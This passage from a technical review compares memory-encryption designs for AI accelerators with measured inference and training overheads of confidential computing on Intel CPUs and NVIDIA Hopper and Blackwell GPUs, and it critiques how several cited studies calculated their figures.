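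Shrivastava and Sarangi's design, which they renamed Securator for publication in 2023, also removes the individual tags from memory. The chip computes a tag for each block it writes and combines them all by XOR into one running value, kept in a register. It computes a second value the same way when it reads the blocks back. If the two values match, the chip has read exactly what it wrote. This works only if the next layer reads every block at least once, and the chip detects tampering only after it has used the altered data. It should therefore withhold the answer until the check is complete.

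SeDA also combines tags into one per layer, but first searches for a block size that suits the tiles of neighbouring layers. It can even use a single tag for all the model's weights, but then the result of the check is available only at the end of inference.

When a CPU and an accelerator work on the same data, passing it between them takes extra processing because the CPU protects memory in 64-byte lines and the accelerator in larger pieces. *TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. According to Wang and colleagues' comparison, it uses tile-sized units for both version numbers and tags.

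### Comparing the simulated costs

Every figure below comes from a simulation of inference and compares a protected chip with the same chip unprotected. The first two groups are for a server chip based on Google's first TPU, an AI accelerator with 24 megabytes of on-chip memory. The last group is for a much smaller chip with a 240-kilobyte buffer.

| Simulated by | Protection | Extra memory traffic | Throughput lost |
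|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Intel-style | 35.3% | 20% |
| | GuardNN, encryption and tags | 2.4% | About 5% |
| Xuan and colleagues | SGX-style, 64-byte blocks | 30% | 22.0% |
| | MGX, 64-byte blocks | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| | MGX, 512-byte blocks | Less than with 64-byte blocks | 4.3% |
| | SeDA | 0.12% | Under 1% |
| Shrivastava and Sarangi | SGX-style | Not given | 32% |
| | TNPU | 17% more than Securator | 22% |
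| | GuardNN, 64-byte blocks | 40% more than Securator | 44% |
| | Securator | Not given | About 10%, from its reported speedup over TNPU |

The traffic figures are believable because simple arithmetic gives similar results. Reading 64-byte blocks in order with full protection should add about 27% to memory traffic, and the simulated SGX scheme added 30%. Removing the version numbers and tree leaves only the tags, which should add 12.5%, and the simulated MGX scheme added the same amount.

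The throughput cost is less certain, because two evaluations of GuardNN produced very different results. Hua and colleagues sized the block covered by each tag to match the accelerator's large transfers, using 512-byte blocks in their prototype. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated GuardNN with 64-byte blocks and no tag cache, so every data access required a separate tag access. They argue that 512-byte blocks are impractical because such blocks force the next layer to read data in a particular order. Their simulated chip also had about a hundredth of the on-chip memory, so it probably used external memory more often.

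SeDA's advantage also depends on the baseline. Xuan and colleagues report that it reduces overhead by more than 12%, but it saves only about three to four percentage points compared with MGX using 512-byte blocks.

GuardNN's text gives the average slowdown for inference as "1.05%", but the actual figure is probably about 5%, because the table lists 1.05× for VGG-16 and Hua and colleagues describe that elsewhere as 5%. For training, the simulated Intel-style protection added 37.8% to memory traffic and slowed execution by a factor of 1.29 compared with no protection. GuardNN added 2.3% to memory traffic, with a slowdown of probably about 7%.

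### GuardNN and its FPGA prototype

GuardNN also removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. The user authenticates the accelerator directly and sends it encrypted weights and inputs. Software on the untrusted CPU still controls which operation runs next, but none of the accelerator's instructions can output private data unencrypted.

The CPU supplies the version numbers for reading a layer's output. If one is wrong, the accelerator decrypts the data to nonsense and the user gets a wrong answer, but no secrets leak to the CPU. The accelerator itself generates the version numbers for writing, because reusing one could expose data.

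GuardNN can therefore protect confidentiality without the overhead of integrity checks. A CPU enclave cannot safely do this, because its software is allowed to output secrets, and an attacker who altered the software could make it do so. Users who also want to verify GuardNN's answers can turn on integrity protection. The accelerator then hashes the inputs, weights, outputs and sequence of instructions, and signs the hashes.

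Hua and colleagues built the encryption-only version on a Xilinx FPGA by adding AES circuits and a small control processor to CHaiDNN. They tested four image networks with eight combinations of numerical precision and number of multiplier circuits. The overhead ranged from 0.2% to 3.1% and was highest for ResNet in the fastest configuration. Most of the overhead occurred because three AES circuits could not always keep up with the memory. Adding a fourth reduced the maximum to 1.9%. Each AES circuit increased the accelerator's use of lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic elements, by 8.2%, so three increased it by about a quarter.

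The prototype shows that the encryption works on a real chip with little slowdown. It did not check tags in memory, and its FPGA could not securely attest the bitstream, so Hua and colleagues present it mainly as a functional demonstration. Starting a session took 23.1 milliseconds, which matters little because it happens once. Signing an answer took 4.8 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 3 milliseconds the fastest configuration took to process an AlexNet image. Signing the answer for every image could therefore reduce throughput by far more than 3%, unless the control processor signed one answer while the accelerator worked on the next.

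### What the simulations leave out

The simulated chips are much slower than those that run today's large models. SeDA's server chip reads memory at 20 gigabytes per second, compared with more than 3,000 for an H100. Hua and colleagues estimate that 344 small AES circuits could keep up with the first TPU, using 0.3% more chip area and 1.8% more power, but confirming this would require building the chip.

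The GuardNN, Securator and SeDA studies mostly used networks for images, speech and recommendations. None simulated a chat service whose KV cache grows with every token and whose software decides at run time where to store it. MGX's method could in principle handle such a cache, since it requires only that each write to an address get a new version number. But the software would have to maintain that rule while it frees and reuses memory for different customers.

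Protecting memory in large blocks is harder on GPUs than on specialised accelerators because GPU programs access memory in pieces of many sizes. Wang and colleagues consider purely large-block protection unsuitable for GPUs. Some GPU designs instead share one counter across a region (for example, 128 kilobytes) and switch to a separate counter for each 128-byte block if the program updates the region unevenly.

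A simulation of the accelerator alone also leaves out the time spent exchanging data with the CPU. Wang and colleagues simulated language models of 1.1 to 9 billion parameters on a system whose CPU and accelerator used different block sizes. The extra work added 48–73% to the time before the first token and 40–45% to decoding time. These figures depend on the assumption that each encryption or tag calculation takes 40 clock cycles. Attaching the accelerator directly through TDISP would remove the bounce buffer, but the system would still have to re-encrypt data to match the receiving chip's block size.

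Performance simulations also cannot establish that a design is secure, as SeDA's method of saving circuitry illustrates. An AES circuit produces only 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block normally needs four. SeDA runs AES once per block and derives the other pads by XORing the result with the round keys, which AES generates internally from the main key. If the round keys are the same for every block, the differences between the pads are too. An attacker who knows the contents of one block can work out these differences, and then needs to know only 16 bytes of any other block to decrypt the rest. Xuan and colleagues also describe a variant whose round keys depend on the block's address and version number. This would remove the pattern, but they present it as a way to produce more pads, not as a security fix.

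## Measured inference cost with protection switched on and off

Companies already sell CPUs and GPUs with enclaves, so researchers can measure the overhead on real hardware. In most published measurements, language models lose between zero and about 40% of their throughput when protection is switched on. The encryption itself causes little of this loss, which depends mainly on how often the CPU and GPU communicate and whether the serving software waits while they do.

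### CPU enclaves

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 on Intel servers in SGX and in TDX virtual machines. On a single processor, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128, the 7-billion-parameter model ran 4.8–6.2% slower in SGX than on the bare machine. SGX slowed the model less than TDX did because it needed no virtual machine, which slowed inference by 1.8–5.4% even without protection. Five other models of similar size had overheads of 3.1–13.1%. The paper's summary figures, overheads under 10% for throughput and under 20% for latency, therefore fit most but not all of the single-processor tests.

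Memory encryption caused much of the slowdown. Serving more requests together reduced the overhead because the processor did more arithmetic with each weight it decrypted. With 16-bit numbers, TDX's overhead fell from 7–10% to 4–7% as the batch grew. Longer prompts also reduced the overhead, up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that length, the KV cache outgrew the processor's caches and the overhead rose again.

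Overhead was much higher on servers with two processors, at 12–24% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX. The link between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it, and the TDX and SGX drivers ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use, so data often ended up in the wrong one's memory. Llama 2 70B needs two processors because it does not fit in the memory of one. Under TDX it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read. Better drivers could remove part of this overhead, but not the part caused by encrypting the link.

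CPU enclaves can still be cheaper for light use. At Google Cloud's prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as TDX when the server handled few requests at once, and the same at 128 requests. Intel supplied the servers and part of the funding for the study.

### One Hopper GPU

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported an overhead below 7% for most queries in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, and later work most often starts from that figure. They used vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. On an H100 answering one request at a time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 6.9% of its speed and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 lost 4.6%. Protection added a similar amount of time per token to both, 0.56 milliseconds for Llama and 0.69 for Phi-3, but Phi-3 took nearly twice as long per token without protection.

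A 70-billion-parameter Llama showed no measurable loss on the H100, but it ran at only 2.5 tokens per second, or about 400 milliseconds per token, in a compressed form that the software handled slowly. A delay of a millisecond or two would be undetectable at that speed, so the result is weak evidence about a well-tuned 70B model. On the newer H200, the losses were 8.8% for the 8B model and 2.3% for the 70B.

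Chrapek and colleagues' H100 results are similar. The loss for Llama 2 7B was 7.5% with small batches and short prompts, and fell to 4.4% as both grew. The team rented confidential and ordinary machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the protected and unprotected runs may have used different physical hardware.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré found an even stronger effect of model size in *Mind the Trust Gap*. Averaged over several batch sizes, a 3-billion-parameter model on an H100 lost 22% and a 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.3%. But their overhead grew at batches of 32 and above, the opposite of what Chrapek and colleagues saw, and the paper does not explain why.

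*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a Google Cloud machine. Switching protection on cut Mistral-7B's throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed.

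The reported times to the first token mostly measure queueing. Mistral received 10 requests per second, but in a separate test the same type of machine completed only about 1.5 per second. Requests piled up, and the average wait for the first token was 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it. This 21.8% increase mainly shows that the protected machine cleared its queue more slowly.

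The separate test, which raised the number of simultaneous requests step by step, is more useful for planning. Qwen3 reached its maximum throughput at 32 requests with protection and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 seconds without. Protection can therefore make a service running close to its limit much slower for users, even though throughput falls by less than a fifth.

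Schambach and colleagues report the largest overhead for a model that stays on a single Hopper GPU. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 8-bit weights on an H200, using NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM software, and found a throughput overhead of 35.0–62.8%, with each token taking 35.2–73.9% longer. Throughput overhead usually means the loss as a share of the unprotected speed, but a 62.8% loss by that definition would make each token take 169% longer. They probably divided by the protected speed instead, in which case the losses are about 26–39%.

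Attestation adds a delay only when a session starts. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds to attest the virtual machine and the GPU, with the verifier on the same server. Biderman and colleagues measured 2–6 seconds when the check used Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services.

### Twelve microseconds per command

To run a model, the CPU sends the GPU a stream of commands. Each one starts a kernel, a small GPU program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. In confidential mode, the commands travel through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid timed these commands on a B200, using a test program with no serving software. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. Confidential mode did not lengthen the wait for the GPU to finish.

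This difference accounts for the slowdown of their 9-billion-parameter model, whose throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second in vLLM. The server handled eight requests together, so each decoding step produced eight tokens:

- without protection, 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 milliseconds per step
- with protection, 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 milliseconds per step

vLLM sends roughly 185 commands per step. At 12 microseconds each, these should add 2.2 milliseconds, which is very close to the measured difference of 2.28 milliseconds. The match is not a fully independent test, because Asad and Grunseid also infer the number of commands from the measured delay.

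A CUDA graph removes most of these commands. The software records a fixed sequence of kernels once, and the CPU then starts the whole sequence with a single command. Asad and Grunseid tested this with a mock decoding step of about 181 kernels. When the CPU sent the kernels one at a time, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When a single graph contained all of them, confidential mode lengthened it from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, an increase of 4%.

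Real serving software gains less because it cannot always record the whole step. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, so about 185 commands remained. Turning graphs off completely cut the same model's throughput by 48%, from 246 to 127 tokens per second.

Twelve microseconds per command is a minimum. The imitation step slowed by 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per command, when the CPU sent its kernels separately. With all eight GPUs in one protected group, Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per command. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports a similar pattern on the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, where a command took 7.4 microseconds without protection and 26 with it. Moving from one GPU to several doubled the overhead. On Hopper, protection only doubled the time per command, and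 adding GPUs made little difference.

Encryption accounts for little of this time, so a faster AES circuit would not help much. In Asad and Grunseid's decoding test, the encryption library used 0.5% of the CPU's time. Verma and Drean traced most of the delay to the setup before encryption, but they could not find the cause because NVIDIA's firmware is closed.

### Waiting for each token

After each decoding step, the CPU copies the new tokens back from the GPU. The copy is small, but its timing matters because serving software normally requests it and then prepares the next step while the GPU is still working. vLLM's *SemiAnalysis InferenceMAX* (2025) describes this overlap, called asynchronous scheduling, as a way to eliminate the GPU's idle time.

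Confidential mode breaks the overlap between CPU and GPU work. The tokens must pass through a bounce buffer, and the CPU must decrypt them. The copy request, which normally returns at once, blocks the program until the data has arrived, so the CPU prepares the next step late and the GPU has to wait for it.

On a B200 running Qwen3-8B in SGLang, another open-source serving program, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34–39%. With 64 requests in progress, the GPU was busy 74% of the time without protection and 57% with it. They then ran a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model whose design prevents this overlap, because each step needs the result of the one before. Confidential mode therefore had no overlap to remove, and the loss was only 1.7–2.8%.

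The remedy is to give the copy to a second CPU thread, which waits for the tokens while the main thread prepares the next step. On one GPU, this change and related patches cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. With the patches and full CUDA graphs, Qwen2.5-72B showed no loss beyond measurement noise for up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, its median loss was 1.2% and its worst was 6.5%.

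The fall from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds is better evidence that the patches work than Asad and Grunseid's summary, a reduction from 35–39% to under 1%. The first figure in that summary comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and the second from a 72-billion-parameter one, which would have hidden more of the overhead anyway.

Another patch fixes how serving software chooses kernels in confidential mode. The software often compares the speed of several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. Confidential mode disables the GPU's usual timers so that attackers cannot learn secrets from them, and without those timers the software may choose a slow version. The patched software reads a different clock on the GPU.

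NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives results for B300 GPUs with these fixes. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, at 14 combinations of load and prompt length and found performance losses of 1.0–7.5%. Its headline of "98%" of normal performance describes the best cases, since only two of the 14 lost 2% or less. NVIDIA also ran the unprotected baseline without symmetric memory, which can speed up communication between GPUs, so a customer who normally uses that option could lose more.

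*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) attributes almost all of the slowdown to a different operation, small copies from the CPU to the GPU. On a B300, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 26% of its throughput with protection on. In the profile, 1,138 of these copies took an average of 1,389 microseconds each with protection and 32 without, which accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. The paper rules out the time spent sending commands as the cause, partly because a CUDA graph of 96,000 matrix multiplications ran at the same speed in both modes.

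That test is inconclusive because a graph removes the commands whose delay is in question. Asad and Grunseid, and separately Verma and Drean, measured slower commands directly, and NVIDIA also describes the delay in submitting work as often the larger factor. In Yin and Wang's own tests, a 32-byte copy in the other direction took only 40 microseconds, so most of the 1,389 microseconds may be time the program spent waiting for something else. Their attempts to fix the copies one by one saved at most a millisecond per token, while a change to the scheduling recovered much of the loss.

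Yin and Wang turned off asynchronous scheduling, which takes one setting in vLLM, and protected throughput rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The unprotected machine reached 4,153 with the same setting, so by that comparison confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1%. But an operator without protection would leave asynchronous scheduling on and get 4,522 tokens per second, and compared with that figure the loss is 9%.

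They also moved the copy to a second thread, as Asad and Grunseid did. With 512 requests in progress, this raised protected throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 unprotected. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap. Their abstract says it recovered up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the patched throughput as a share of the unprotected throughput. They had to return the hardware before they could repeat the test.

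### When weights and caches cross the link

In normal operation, the weights and KV cache stay on the GPU, and only small messages cross PCIe. PCIe speed matters when a model is loading or doesn't fit in GPU memory.

Asad and Grunseid give two figures for the speed of data transfer to a protected GPU. In a test of different transfer sizes, a protected B200 received about 10 gigabytes per second. Elsewhere they list 3.5, compared with 51.6 without protection, and they do not explain the difference. Yin and Wang's measurements support the higher figure for large transfers. With protection, they measured 11.3 gigabytes per second on a B300 and 10.0 on an H200, compared with about 55 on both without it. At 10 gigabytes per second, the 14 gigabytes of weights in Llama 2 7B take 1.4 seconds to load, compared with about a quarter of a second without protection.

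The lower figure may reflect the kind of memory involved. Programmers usually speed up transfers by using pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, so the GPU can read it directly. A protected GPU cannot read it directly. With protection on, Verma and Drean measured 4–11 gigabytes per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory, so the usual advice to pin memory is wrong in confidential mode.

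One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU session (CUDA context), and adding threads does not help. Asad and Grunseid found that speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second with 16 threads. Yin and Wang instead opened several sessions on the same GPU and reached 34 gigabytes per second. Opening these sessions in advance was one of several changes that cut the loading time of a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. Much of the gain came from replacing a slow model loader, which would also speed up loading on an unprotected GPU.

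*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied a server with one H100 that switched between three models of 7–8 billion parameters, holding only one at a time. Throughput was 45–70% higher without protection, so protection reduced it by 31–41%. When requests had to finish within 40 seconds, about 70% met the limit without protection and 50% with it. Once a model had loaded, it processed requests equally fast in both modes, so the loss came from loading.

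The extreme case is a model larger than the GPU's memory. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran OPT-66B, whose weights take 132 gigabytes, on an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The server had to fetch part of the model from the CPU's memory repeatedly, and confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2%. They then predicted which data the GPU would need next and encrypted it in advance. Each message is encrypted with the next value of a shared counter, so a wrong guess may also make everything prepared after it unusable. PipeLLM reduces this waste by reordering requests and sending empty messages to realign the counters. Throughput losses fell below 19.6% across models of 13 to 175 billion parameters.

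Protection can also delay responses when a KV cache moves to CPU memory and back. In Yin and Wang's test on a B300, a user whose cache had to return to the GPU waited 935 milliseconds for the first token with protection on and 405 with it off. Turning off asynchronous scheduling cut the protected wait to 413 milliseconds, because the cache no longer shared the encrypted channel with the scheduler's small copies.

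### Several GPUs

On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting NVLink traffic reduced the bandwidth of large transfers by 11–18%, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. Small writes slowed more, with latency rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The paper lists a 10% loss for all-reduce, but its figures of 185 gigabytes per second without protection and 156 with it give a 16% loss.

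The effect on a whole model is smaller, because GPUs spend only part of each step communicating. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters and uses 6 billion for each token, with the patches, 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests. On eight GPUs, the model lost 2.8% of its throughput in one set of five runs and 3.6% in another. On four, it lost 1.5% and delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. With four GPUs, each all-reduce involves half as many GPUs and moves less encrypted data.

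The length of the answer affects the loss from protection more than the number of GPUs does. During prefill, the GPUs exchange results for the whole prompt at once and have to wait for NVLink. During decode, they exchange results for one new token per request, and most of the delay overlaps with memory reads. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 7.0% for 1,024. A service that reads long documents and returns a short label will therefore lose more than one that writes long reports.

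The loss also depends on how the model is divided across GPUs. In tests with 256-token answers, MiniMax, with its attention layers split across GPUs, lost 9.0% at 4,000 input tokens and 14.5% at 32,000. Qwen3.5-397B, which kept each request's attention on one GPU, lost 11.1% at 4,000 and 1.9% at 32,000. The two models differ in other ways, but we would expect these opposite trends if the loss comes from GPUs exchanging data for attention.

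Encryption may not cause all of the slowdown. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to each exchange between GPUs on the B300 and 9–13 microseconds on the H200, which does not encrypt NVLink. They attribute most of this to a fixed delay in starting each exchange. Confidential mode on Blackwell also disables multicast, which lets the switch between GPUs add up their results. The switch is outside the protected boundary and cannot read the data, so the GPUs must do the addition themselves.

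Without software tuned for confidential mode, these delays become very large. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a very large open model, in vLLM on eight B300s. With a single short request, confidential mode made each token take 118% longer and cut throughput to 52% of its normal level. With 32 long requests, throughput fell to 70%. They also tested speculative decoding, which normally saves time by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking them together. But it requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU, and on a single GPU it roughly tripled the overhead of confidential mode to about 70%.

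### Memory and energy

A B200 in confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes for data that the driver moves into protected memory. The amount is fixed when the driver starts and does not grow with the model. It is 0.4% of the 183 gigabytes available, or enough KV cache for about 1,400 tokens of Llama 2 7B.

Asad and Grunseid also conclude that confidential mode does not affect energy use, but their figures support this only for tuned software. When running Qwen3-8B without the patches, the GPU drew 687 watts unprotected and 543 watts protected, because protection left it idle for more of the time. Throughput also fell, from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. Dividing power by throughput shows that protection raised energy per token by 29%, from 0.062 joules to 0.080. For the Nemotron model, which had no overlap even without protection, energy per token was about the same or slightly lower with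 protection. These figures exclude the energy used by the CPU, which does the encryption.

### Why published losses run from about zero to 40%

Each loss below is a share of the unprotected throughput.

| Benchmark | Hardware | Model or workload | Throughput lost | Employer or funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU | Llama 2 7B | 5–11% | ETH Zurich, part-funded by Intel |
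| | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% | |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | 8B to 70B | 7% to none | Phala |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3B and 32B | 22% and 0.3% | Stanford |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B | 15.0% and 17.5% | Anonym (Mozilla) |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 26–39% | Scontain, TU Dresden, STACKIT |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Three models taking turns | 31–41% | University of Murcia, IBM |
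| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | Confidential.ai |
| | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched | Under 1% at up to 32 requests | |
| | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 1.5% or about 3% | |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, patched | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models, standard software | 1–28% | Phala |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | Gemma 4 31B, standard software | 11–22% | Tinfoil |

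NVIDIA, Intel, IBM, Phala, Scontain, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil all sell some form of confidential computing and so have a commercial interest in reporting low performance losses, though Phala and Tinfoil report some of the highest. A company that tunes serving software also benefits from reporting a high loss for the standard version and a low loss for its own. The results for tuned software therefore most need independent replication.

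Much of the spread arises because confidential mode adds a nearly fixed delay to steps of very different lengths. If it adds 2.28 milliseconds to each step, throughput falls by 34% when the step originally took 4.5 milliseconds, 9% when it took 22, and 0.6% when it took 400. Small models, small batches, low-precision weights and faster GPUs all shorten the step and so increase the percentage lost. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. Overheads measured on older GPUs may therefore underestimate the loss on newer ones unless the software also improves.

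The size of the delay depends on the software. A model whose kernels run from a CUDA graph, with a second thread collecting the tokens, can lose almost no speed with protection on, while standard software loses a third on the same GPU. The version of the serving program therefore matters as much as the GPU model, and a figure that omits it is hard to use. Workloads that keep moving weights or caches across PCIe differ because their delay grows with the amount of data moved.

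A light test load can also hide the loss of throughput. Yin and Wang sent a 120-billion-parameter model only 1.19 requests per second, and throughput fell by just 1.1% because the server had enough spare capacity to keep up while running more slowly. An operator who wants to know how many extra GPUs to buy needs a test at full load that compares the protected server with the fastest unprotected configuration the operator would otherwise use.

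## Training inside GPU enclaves, emulated and measured

GPUs exchange more data in training than in inference. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions for a batch of examples, and a backward pass, which computes a gradient for every weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic. In data-parallel training, the GPUs exchange all these gradients at each step before updating the weights. When engineers split the layers across GPUs instead, the GPUs exchange intermediate results in both passes. On untrusted links, every transfer needs encryption and an authentication tag check.

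Training avoids one delay that slows inference, because the CPU doesn't need to read back a token before it prepares the next step. New examples cross PCIe only once per step, which is little data for text but not for images. In Lee and colleagues' two-GPU tests, encrypting and tagging batches of 1,024 images took 6–9% of the protected running time.

### Counting cryptographic operations

Lee and colleagues studied data-parallel training with the ring all-reduce, which takes 2(n − 1) steps on n GPUs. In each step, a GPU encrypts and tags the chunk it sends, then checks and decrypts the chunk it receives. Each GPU therefore performs 4(n − 1) cryptographic operations per all-reduce.

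PyTorch, the training software they used, does not wait for the backward pass to finish. It collects gradients in "buckets" and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so the transfers overlap with the remaining arithmetic. If a training step needs k all-reduces, the total for each GPU is:

cryptographic operations per training step = 4k(n − 1)

ResNet-50, a small image model, needs five all-reduces, which take 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, needs 142 all-reduces, which take 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations.

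Going from four to eight GPUs increases the data each GPU sends by 17% but the number of operations by 133%. The data grows slowly because each chunk is 1/n of a bucket, so a GPU sends 1.5 times the size of its gradients with four GPUs and 1.75 times with eight. Which increase matters more depends on whether encryption adds a large fixed overhead to each operation.

### Slowdowns of 3 to 82 times under emulation

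All of Lee and colleagues' multi-GPU results come from emulation because no driver supported encrypted training across GPUs. They used their own GPU programs for the encryption and tagging.

On four GPUs, protected training took 8.68 times as long as unprotected training on average across six models. ResNet-50 slowed by a factor of 3.29 and GPT-2 XL by 41.6. The average is probably a geometric mean, because the two GPT-2 models alone would bring an ordinary average to about 14. On eight GPUs, the average slowdown was a factor of 16. GPT-2 XL slowed by a factor of 81.8, and encryption and tagging took 98.8% of its running time. As a multiple of the unprotected step time, the time added to each GPT-2 XL step roughly doubled between four and eight GPUs. That increase is much closer to the growth in operations than to the growth in data, so most of the added time in the emulation was a fixed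 amount per operation.

Larger buckets reduce this overhead because they need fewer all-reduces. Lee and colleagues raised the bucket setting for GPT-2 XL to 400 megabytes, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The overhead per transfer was 1.6 times as large, but the total cryptographic overhead fell by 90%. An 800-megabyte setting was worse because it removed only one more transfer and the tagging program had already used up the GPU's parallel capacity.

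With the 400-megabyte setting, Lee and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four. The four-GPU figure does not fit the others. They also report that tuning made protected training 7.31 times faster, but 41.6 divided by 7.31 is 5.7, not 3.03. Removing 90% of the cryptographic overhead would likewise leave a slowdown of about 5 times. The reported count of nine transfers is also doubtful, because at 430 megabytes each they carry only 3.9 gigabytes, and GPT-2 XL's gradients take about 6 gigabytes. Larger buckets clearly helped, but the remaining slowdown could be anywhere from 3 to 6 times.

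Switching from a ring all-reduce to a tree all-reduce made training take 1.81 times as long. In a tree, the GPUs in the middle combine results from two others and pass them on, so they did most of the encryption while the other GPUs waited.

To validate the emulation, Lee and colleagues trained the same models on one H100, first in NVIDIA's real confidential mode and then with their own programs. The running times differed by 16% for ResNet-50, 13% for ResNet-101 and 1.3% on average for the language models. They attribute the difference to the CPU, where their encryption reached 1.82 gigabytes per second, compared with the 4 that NVIDIA claims. Because a single GPU has no gradients to exchange, the test could not show whether their GPU programs encrypt gradients as fast as NVIDIA's circuits do.

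### Measured training on Hopper and Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models with 16-bit numbers on eight B200 GPUs, which encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. Protection increased the time per step by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, for a 41-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The increase was 11%, from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds, for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, which sends each token to only a few of its sub-networks.

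Verma and Drean published a second set of measurements in the same month. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They ran each test once with protection and once without, and took the median speed after warm-up.

| Study | GPUs | NVLink encryption | Workload | Step time with protection | Throughput lost |
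|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four | Emulated | ResNet-50, data-parallel | 3.29× | 70% |
| | Four | Emulated | GPT-2 XL, data-parallel | 41.6× | 98% |
| | Two | Emulated | GPT-2 XL, fully sharded | 1.21× | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Hardware | 41B dense, 16-bit | 1.13× | 12% |
| | Eight B200s | Hardware | 41B dense, 8-bit | 1.24× | 19% |
| | Eight B200s | Hardware | 43B mixture of experts | 1.11× | 10% |
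| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | None | Gemma 4 31B, full | 1.22× | 18.0% |
| | Eight H200s | None | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48× | 32.3% |
| | Eight B300s | Hardware | Llama 3.3 70B, full | 1.27× | 21.0% |
| | Eight B300s | Hardware | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42× | 29.7% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute their whole training overhead to encrypted communication between GPUs and conclude that software cannot remove it. Their link measurements make that attribution doubtful, because encryption made each all-reduce transfer take only about 19% longer. For slower transfers alone to lengthen a training step by 13%, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of the unprotected step waiting for transfers.

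Full fine-tuning on H200s lost 18% of its throughput, even though NVLink traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. The fixed delays on CPU commands and GPU exchanges, which also slow inference, could explain this loss. Software could reduce some of these delays by sending fewer commands or combining small exchanges.

LoRA's larger slowdowns also suggest that fixed delays matter. LoRA produces gradients for only a small fraction of the weights, so it should slow down less than full fine-tuning if encrypting gradients caused most of the slowdown. It slowed down more on both systems. Verma and Drean attribute this to LoRA doing less arithmetic per step while still needing much of the same coordination, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. They did not time the parts of a step separately to test this.

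Protection added 3.5 seconds to the training step with 8-bit numbers, nearly twice the 1.85 seconds it added with 16-bit numbers. Asad and Grunseid argue that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step, so communication takes up more of it. But without protection, their step took longer with 8-bit numbers (14.5 seconds) than with 16-bit numbers (13.95 seconds). The 8-bit method they used may have added many small exchanges, because it normally makes GPUs share the largest values they have seen. Since 8-bit training brought no speed benefit on this system even without protection, the result may not apply to a better-tuned one.

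### Emulation, parallelism and model size

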